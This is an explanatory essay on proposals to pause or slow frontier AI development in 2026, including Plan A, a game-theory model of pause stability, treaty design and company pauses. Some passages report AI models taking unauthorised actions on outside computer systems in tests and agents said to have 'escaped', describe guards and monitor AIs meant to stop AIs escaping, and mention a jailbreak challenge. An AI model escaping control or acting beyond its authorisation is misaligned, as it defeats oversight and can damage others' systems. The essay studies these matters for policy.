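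### Plan A: continue together, then pause

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a scenario in which American and Chinese cooperation delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group's *AI 2040* calls it Plan A because it is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the two countries make their agreement in 2029, pause frontier development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart it in 2040, according to *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026).

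Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, explains how the deal would work. The two governments would take joint control of new chips, trace about 98.5% of existing ones and move them to data centres that each side could audit. Companies would keep training stronger models there, below a ceiling that both countries would raise at the same time. During the pause, huge numbers of expert-level AIs would work on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. Guards, other AIs and very slow network connections would keep them from escaping.

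MIRI wants to stop before such AIs exist. Scher and colleagues argue that early human-level AIs may be unable to solve alignment quickly, and that AIs capable of solving it would already be dangerous. Alexander replies that countries can't maintain a deal forever. The last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so a university's computers may eventually be enough to train a dangerous model. If that is right, the countries in the deal have a decade or two to solve alignment, and they may need AI's help to do it in time.

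Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, explained the plan's safeguards in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Companies would publish nearly everything about how they train models but keep their conversations with customers private. If the deal collapsed, the two countries would destroy the chips they had added since it began, so a new race would start about where the old one stopped. Each side might hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres. Or the United States might build its data centres in Mongolia and China build in Canada, where a rival could destroy them with less risk of a world war. The first equipment for checking compliance would cost less than $10 billion.

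Kokotajlo's team puts the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5–20%. Even if it did, Kokotajlo estimates a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He supports the plan because he expects the alternatives to be worse. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Chinese developers learn much of what they know from American developers, so slowing the Americans would slow them too.

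Critics have focused on the politics. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan describes in detail how each side could watch the other and destroy its chips, but has no procedures for making decisions. This is a serious gap because the two governments would have to agree repeatedly on how far to raise the ceiling. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points out that Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the countries hosting the data centres have their own interests and would bargain hard. The MIRI draft specifies who decides, but two vetoes could leave it deadlocked.

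### How long could a pause hold?

The compute that builds up during a pause also helps a country that cheats, so one that secretly resumed research two years into the pause would catch up faster than one that cheated on the first day. Gan modeled how this affects an agreement.

The model starts from the AI Futures Project's estimates, with a follower six months behind that would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped advancing. Catching up takes longer than six months because the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from what the leader has already discovered, and there is less left to copy as the gap closes. The leader's response window is therefore 12 months at the start of the pause. It shrinks to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two, although the gap in ability stays the same.

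Gan gives each country a value for each outcome: 2.5 for pausing together, 3.2 for a successful breakout, 1 for an open race, and 0.6 for waiting while its rival advances. If inspectors catch a breakout in time, the other country restarts and both end up in the race. A country whose breakout succeeds with probability q can expect 1 + 2.2q, which is more than the 2.5 from pausing only if q is above 1.5/2.2, or about 68%. Inspectors therefore need only about a 32% chance of catching a breakout within the response window to deter it. As the window shrinks, they need to work faster, and faster monitoring is more expensive.

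| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Average time inspectors may take to find a breakout (months) | Value of pausing, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15 | 0.70 |

By month 24 a pause is worth less than the race, so neither country would agree to it. The two are worth the same at month 18.9, when the window reaches 6.89 months. The next table shows how that date shifts when Gan changes one assumption at a time.

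| Change | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do as much safety research as the leader, and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| A leader that cheats also gets faster as compute grows | 12.4 |
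| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

When monitoring costs half as much, the agreement doesn't break down at month 31.8. After that month, a cheater could no longer catch up before Gan's pause is due to end at month 36.

Nearly all the inputs are assumptions, including the AI Futures Project's two estimates. Gan chose the growth of compute, the cost of monitoring and the values of the outcomes, and notes that there is no evidence on how much countries would give up for survival or control. Gan also assumes that a country loses something important as soon as its rival overtakes it. In the model, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and reaches the top level first. The breakout is therefore not decisive if all that matters is who reaches that level first.

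The values also assume a 40% risk of catastrophe in a race and 10% in a joint pause. Gan's scenario implies 80% and about 2%. With Gan's figures, a country that caught its rival cheating would at first rather stay paused than join the race, so its threat to restart wouldn't be believable. The threat becomes believable after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement then holds only until month 10.4. Fear of the technology makes a joint pause more attractive but can also make the pause harder to enforce.

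Plan A's pause would last 60 months, about three times Gan's baseline and nearly twice the latest date in the table. That doesn't prove it would fail, because Gan's cheat has its full research programme and a growing supply of chips, whereas a secret project under Plan A would have only the chips that auditors had missed. The response window wouldn't shrink if a cheat's supply of chips didn't grow, so MIRI's cap on chip production and Plan A's promise to destroy new chips both address the right problem.

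Other features of Plan A would make the window shorter. By 2035 several countries would have reached the same level, and Gan finds that countries at nearly equal levels have less time to respond. Plan A's pause also begins when AI reaches the level of top experts, whereas Gan's begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering. In the same model, research at the top-expert level is ten times as fast for the same compute. A five-year pause therefore looks possible only if auditors find nearly all the chips and governments limit how many more each country can use.

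### Carlsmith's objections

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic who was writing in a personal capacity, supports restraint in principle. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), he says that people who oppose restraint in every case are in effect planning to die if survival turns out to require it. He wants society to be able to slow down before it knows whether it will need to, which he calls "building the brakes". His doubts are about how the brakes would work between countries that distrust each other.

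Algorithmic research is much harder to monitor than chips, and every improvement in algorithms makes the chips that escape the treaty more useful. Suppose a country hides 1.5% of its chips, the share that Plan A's inspectors expect to miss. If algorithms improved threefold a year, after four years those chips could do as much as all the country's chips could at the start. Alexander reports an estimate that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That is plausible if the supervised projects are improving too. It is harder to believe during a five-year pause, when they aren't improving, unless the deal also greatly slows algorithmic research.

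Carlsmith also thinks it is easier to stop all progress than to decide whether the next step is safe. Foreign evaluators can confirm that a data centre isn't training anything without learning how the company trains its models. To judge whether a new model is safe, they might need its algorithms and other secrets. Plan A would address this by requiring companies to publish their research. That would help safety researchers, but the leading country would lose much of its lead, and anyone violating the treaty could use the published research too.

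His greatest worry is that international restraint would concentrate power in the body that decides who may train advanced AI. A badly designed deal could also help authoritarian governments catch up. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse some of the measures they propose, such as tracking researchers, but answer that the present course is worse because perhaps one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That is a good argument for some public control, but it doesn't show that a council of two governments would use its power well. Plan A would spread power more widely, since each country would regulate its own companies and several countries would have equally capable AI, but more parties would have to keep the deal.

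### Restraint by threat instead of treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of restraint that needs no treaty, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state seems close to dominating the world with AI, its rivals sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if those fail, by bombing its data centres. A state that expects this has little reason to try. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the great powers are already roughly in this position. They suggest that states build data centres far from cities and make clear in advance how they would respond to particular acts, so that sabotage is less likely to start a war.

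Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects doesn't require the rival to sign a treaty, but the comparison with nuclear weapons is weak. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that nobody could miss. A state trying to stop a rival's AI has to strike first, based on a guess about how far the rival's research has got. It may start a war for nothing by striking too early, or strike too late to stop the research. Jason Ross Arnold presses this point in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), and in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that the threats would be reliable. Bombing a data centre also wouldn't destroy copies of the model stored elsewhere or the knowledge of how to train it.

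A larger weakness is that the threat deters a state from pulling ahead, but not from advancing alongside its rivals. Two countries could watch each other carefully, stay level until they both reach superintelligence, and then both lose control of it. Mutual threats can help to enforce a halt, but they don't determine when it should begin.

The treaty proposals use threats too. Article XII of MIRI's proposed treaty would make some sabotage legal, and Plan A would deliberately put each side's new data centres where the other could attack them. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects that mutual vulnerability isn't necessarily stable. In a crisis, each side might want to destroy the other's chips before losing its own. But inspections would at least reduce the guesswork, because each side would know what the other was doing before deciding whether to strike.

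### Who decides that a pause is over?

A pause is supposed to end, but existing treaties offer little guidance on how. Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear weapons, missile defences, warships, germ weapons, the climate and the ozone layer. None contains criteria that would void it entirely. They mostly set out what happens when one country wants to leave before the goal has been reached. The lack of such criteria suited a ban on germ weapons, since nobody expected them to become safe. An AI treaty with no test for success could continue after the danger had passed, or collapse when one party lost patience.

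Such a test is hard to write in advance because it should track the real danger and leave no doubt about whether somebody has passed it. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected AI model. None of them found a method that worked on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found one within five days. A treaty that had relied on the first result would have ended too soon. Counting accidents has a different flaw, because somebody who wanted the pause to continue could cause some deliberately.

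Scher and colleagues suggest lifting their ban once researchers have a several-year record of solving alignment problems and agree that their methods work. They also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to continue development. These conditions are sensible but vague, and the draft's articles contain none of them.

Finke would limit training compute at once and set the conditions for raising the limit later. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions. These would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. The member states would have to approve them, so that the organisation couldn't impose a test that was too lax or too strict. If the members still disagreed after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The idea comes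 from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members agreed to study the problem before they knew what to do about it. The convention set no binding limits in the meantime, and Finke thinks that approach would be too slow for AI.

A member could leave early in extraordinary circumstances by giving four months' notice. Finke intends this for a case in which a country outside the treaty suddenly acquires enough chips to rival the members and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members could be free to respond by the time the new one was ready. MIRI's 12-month notice period would be too long for this, although its draft would let members attack the data centre instead. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

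The four-month notice period makes withdrawal less dangerous, because a departing country stays bound until the period ends and its rivals get those months on top of the response window in Gan's model. The greater risk is the five-year deadline. A government that wanted to race could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and let the agreement lapse, and companies that expected this could spend the final year preparing. Under the MIRI draft, the same deadlock would leave the ban in force. Someone who fears superintelligence more than a permanent halt should prefer MIRI's rule, but governments may be more willing to sign an agreement that ends unless they renew it.

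## The AI slowdown of 2026: what companies and governments have given up so far

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories didn't agree quickly, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium. No leading laboratory stopped, and no government imposed one. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

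In October 2025 the institute went further by calling for an open-ended ban on superintelligence. That call also had no legal force, and the companies continued their work.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks the 2023 appeal came too early. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He argues that the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or act on their own, so studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Bostrom makes a similar case for pausing late. Their argument is fair for laboratory research, but governments could have used six months to start on laws and methods of verification, which were still missing when the companies began asking for them in 2026.

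### What Anthropic stopped promising

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, even if its competitors did not pause. It withdrew that promise in February 2026. In the new policy, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic concludes that if "one AI developer paused development to implement safety measures" while others continued without them, the world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Attack of the Fanboy.

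Anthropic still makes a narrower promise to delay development if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of a catastrophe is significant. It also promised to publish more about its models' risks and to at least match its competitors' safety efforts.

The first condition fits the stopping rule, because the risk falls more when a leader waits than when a laggard does. But if two companies are about level, each can honestly say it isn't leading, and neither has to wait. Anthropic also judges for itself whether the conditions apply.

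### From a warning to a joint statement

Four months later, in June, Anthropic called for a coordinated way to slow AI development. Its essay *When AI builds itself* warned that recursive self-improvement might arrive "sooner than most institutions are prepared for". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Anthropic's model Claude was already writing more than 80% of the company's code, and that no other leading laboratory had explicitly called for a globally coordinated way to pause.

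The proposal gave few details. Scientific American reports that Anthropic offered the agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. All the leading laboratories would have to take part, and they would need a credible way to show that they had slowed down.

Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he didn't think it was "a genuine call to slow down". Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that days earlier Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. A company with mixed motives can still be right about a danger, so these suspicions justify demanding commitments that outsiders can check more than they justify ignoring the warning.

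Willison (2026) quotes a proposal from Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, that would have tested Anthropic's sincerity. The lab with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could. The frontier would probably still advance, because the others could use the model to build a better one and take the lead, although Howard, who doesn't want AI research to slow down, thought it would stand still by definition. Anthropic adopted a small part of the idea in November.

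In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), among them Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI research, because competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. Developing these tools is close to what Carlsmith calls building the brakes. The signatories did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told reporters that pacing was "in everyone's interest".

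Some signers wanted a mild slowdown. Dean Ball, quoted by Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, wrote that he and most of the signers he knew wanted a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". By that standard, the slowdown could work even if AI advanced faster in 2027 than in 2026, as long as it would have advanced even faster without it.

### Pauses for repairs

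Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that AI models had taken unauthorised actions on outside computer systems during tests. OpenAI and Anthropic then stopped some of their work.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a way of training models by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August 2026, the company reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It also estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the compute needed for the monitored work.

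The pause didn't keep new models off the market for long. On 7 August OpenAI had said it was slowing the release of its Astra model because of the model's hacking abilities, but Fortune (2026) reports that it began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September. On 25 September, after another incident, OpenAI said it was again pausing the training of its most advanced models (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). Four weeks later it said it had resumed training after tightening security and barring internet access (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*).

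In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, Anthropic described its own pauses. It had stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its internal ones, and shut down its riskier training environments for several weeks. Most of this work had resumed by the time of publication. In April, before the incidents, it had also frozen all changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work.

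The companies took these steps without any promise from a rival, which disproves the strongest version of the competition argument, that competition prevents any company from slowing down at all. But the pauses lasted only weeks and covered just part of the work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* sums up the two companies' position as "neither is stopping". The companies also had selfish reasons to pause, because they used the time to fix faults that could have led to lawsuits or new regulation.

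Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called OpenAI's pause a positive sign. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argues that laboratories should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, and that pacing doesn't mean a delay of fixed length. Leaving the length open is sensible because it's hard to know in advance how long a repair will take, but the weakness of this approach is that each company decided for itself when it had done enough.

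### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei called for a slower pace across the industry. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. Since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors, and the incidents suggested that more capable models with similar flaws could do catastrophic damage within six to twelve months. He thought an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Under his proposal, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

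His plan has three steps, and Anthropic bound itself only to the first.

| Step | Who has to act | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's. | Each company | Anthropic has committed itself and begun. |
| Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed. | Companies, with government support | They have set no common limit on speed. |
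| Democracies coordinate with authoritarian governments. | The United States, China and others | Washington and Beijing have agreed to talk. |

The first step is worth having even though it doesn't slow anything down by itself, because a promise to wait means little if nobody outside the company can check whether it is waiting. In October, Anthropic agreed to an independent assessment by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

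Within nine hours of Amodei's essay, the heads of three competing laboratories had endorsed it. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes their messages. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed working through. All three were expressing opinions, and none set a limit on his own company.

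David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the talk of a slowdown was either an election stunt or a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules written to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. He and others also argued that a slowdown would let America's adversaries catch up. These arguments conflict, because a company that accepted his dare would give China the chance to catch up that he feared.

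Amodei largely accepts the argument about China. He wrote that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead and create a serious security risk. This limits what his second step can achieve without his third. He later estimated that the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, which at best matches the low end of the year or two he hopes to gain.

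### The 14-day wait

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposes a law that would make companies wait before using a significantly better model to improve its successors. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it. Anthropic won't wait that long on its own, but as an experiment it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. This shorter wait covers only research meant to make future models more capable, so Anthropic could still use the new model to study safety.

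Anthropic also delayed the start of pretraining for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a model. Amodei said the company would wait longer if security and alignment weren't good enough by then. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical staff moved from work on more capable models to safety and security projects. The company says it found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

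Readers had no way to tell how much of this Anthropic would have done anyway. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suspected that the company had just finished pretraining other models and would now spend the time on later stages of training, as part of its normal cycle. Another replied that somebody would probably blow the whistle if the company used such a public statement as cover for racing ahead. Embedded evaluators could settle the question if they were free to publish what they saw.

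Anthropic had first sold shares to the public earlier that month, and The Straits Times interprets the gap between 14 days and 60 as a sign of pressure from investors. But the shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. We can't tell why from one morning's trading, but the rise doesn't support the idea that investors punish any delay.

Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that it can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but he gives no test for that change of mind, so rivals and governments can't plan for it.

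OpenAI responded the same day. According to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and changing limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. These proposals were also for the whole industry.

### How much time the new measures would gain

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, makes a simple estimate of how much time 14-day waits would gain. If Anthropic can no longer stop its AI after six more generations of Claude, and all progress halts during one wait per generation, the waits delay that point by 6 × 14 = 84 days.

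Even that overstates the loss, because research continues during the wait. Suppose each new model makes research 50% faster than the one before. During the wait, the company keeps working with the old model at two-thirds of the new speed. A 14-day wait then loses only a third of that time, or about 4.7 days, and six generations lose 28 days.

Two teams have used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to make more careful estimates. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, looks at two milestones: AI that can fully automate AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, look at superintelligence.

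| Length of wait | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | – |

Both teams used versions of the same model, so their agreement is weak evidence that the figures are right, and Lifland warns that the uncertainty is high. The estimates are still useful for comparing the measures with Amodei's hope of gaining a year or two. A 60-day wait would gain about four months. If each day of waiting kept gaining 2.1 days, gaining a full year would require a wait of almost six months after every new AI model. The required wait may be even longer, because the 60-day wait gains slightly less per day than the 14-day one.

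In Lifland's model, postponing the training run makes even less difference, delaying dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues in the meantime. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Lifland is right, Anthropic has also given up less than Amodei suggests, since a delay that barely slows its research would do little to help a rival catch up.

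Lifland still welcomes the 14-day wait, partly as practice. A company that has never kept its best model away from its own researchers will learn how to do it, and evaluators will learn how to check that it has. The benefit to safety depends on how the company uses the time. Gan estimates that a month's complete pause would lower a 75% risk to about 72%, which suggests that a few weeks would have only a modest effect, even if safety research goes well.

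### Should one company stop by itself?

Häggström thinks the plan falls far short. He compares the AI companies to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. In September he described Amodei's plan as slowing to 50 km/h, and after the November essay he revised that to 85. He says the driver should stop the car. In his view, people on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever their competitors do.

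This position is called SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Scott Alexander has argued against it, while Häggström, Mowshowitz and the programmer Vitalik Buterin have defended it. Its merits depend largely on what the other companies would do next.

Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, gives an example in which stopping is a bad bet. He supposes that AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it, but only 60% if a competitor does. If Anthropic is sure to win the race, dropping out doubles the risk of AI going badly from 20% to 40%.

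The result changes if Anthropic might lose. If it has a 50% chance of winning, staying in the race carries a 30% risk. If a general halt would be safe and Anthropic's exit might persuade everyone else to stop, dropping out would be better as long as the chance of persuading them was above 25%. If Anthropic was otherwise sure to win, that chance would have to be above 50%. Nobody knows what the chance is. In 1950 Truman's advisers couldn't explain why Stalin would follow an American example. Altman has said publicly that the frontier needs pacing, which makes imitation more likely, but it is much easier for him to agree with an essay than to give up a product.

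Lifland instead proposes that American developers pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that they are serious, while their government tries hard to negotiate an international deal along the lines of MIRI's draft or Plan A. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the developers would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. This addresses part of the fear of losing to China, because the pause ends if it fails to bring a deal. But the pause would still use up some of America's short lead, and the Americans would have to judge correctly whether China was refusing a deal or only bargaining.

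Lifland also disagrees with Amodei about how much time is needed. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks this would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so a domestic slowdown can't be enough. If he is right, the third of Amodei's steps, which Anthropic can do least about, matters most.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, attacks the reasoning behind Anthropic itself. Amodei says the company leads a "race to the top", in which it shows that careful practices are possible and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is drawing others into two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence. That is a bad trade if even the best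 practices are inadequate, as he thinks they are. He adds that Amodei concedes a company can set an example from second place, though Amodei says the example works better from the lead. This is a strong reply because the concession removes much of the reason for staying in front.

Another objection to all these plans is that it's undemocratic for private companies to choose the pace, since their managers answer to shareholders while the danger falls on everyone. Amodei agrees that society must have a say, and his proposed law would let the government block both releases and internal training. Until such a law exists, though, the companies decide whether to speed up or slow down.

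### Why competitors can't simply sign an agreement

American AI companies that want to slow down could get into legal trouble by agreeing to do so together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and cartels have often raised prices by agreeing to limit output. If OpenAI and Anthropic promised each other to wait 60 days before using a new model, the government or their customers might sue them. Section 1 would not apply if each company decided separately to wait, because they would have made no agreement.

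Antitrust regulators have good reason to distrust deals between companies to slow research, because they can harm the public as easily as protect it. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and the carmakers settled the case by agreeing not to do so.

Companies that agree to slow AI development may not be able to defend the agreement in an antitrust case by saying it is for safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a rule against competing on price by arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument and said that anyone who thinks competition itself is dangerous should take the matter to Congress. An agreement to slow AI because racing is dangerous looks similar, although no court has ruled on one.

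Companies have more freedom to share information about dangers, write common safety standards or lobby together for a law. They can also ask the Justice Department in advance how it would view a plan. Amodei says only that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, and Anthropic asks for a mechanism that is "lawful, verifiable, effective". The law is a real obstacle to agreements, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic waits 14 days instead of 60, since it could wait longer on its own.

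### What governments have done

Governments have mostly made statements and agreed to talk. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators for the whole industry, but companies are free to decline them.

In September, after a summit with China, the United States announced regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The channel doesn't limit anyone's research, but it could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if a model from one country damaged computers in the other. The two governments would also need this kind of contact before they could verify a treaty.

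Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement from the talks included that agreement. Without written terms, inspectors can't check whether either country is complying.

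On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signers promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limit on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Two weeks later António Guterres called for a global framework with independent oversight within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

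Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office says Andy Burnham will use the presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has indicated that these international principles should come before a British AI law.

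Vague agreements sometimes lead to firm ones, as the Vienna Convention led to the Montreal Protocol within two years. But the countries involved had more time, because ozone depletion was growing over decades, while Amodei is worried about the next six to twelve months.

Binding rules have come mainly from American states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't limit how fast they may develop AI. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders has been pushing for a mandatory pause and a ban on the most advanced AI. Amodei wants a milder federal law that requires risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and the 60-to-90-day wait. It would leave states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz disagrees with Amodei about much else but agrees that states should keep this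 freedom and that companies should stay liable for the harm they cause.

A federal waiting period would apply to every American developer. Because Congress would impose it, the companies wouldn't need an agreement that might break antitrust law. It wouldn't cover developers in China, so Congress would have to decide how much of the American lead to give up.
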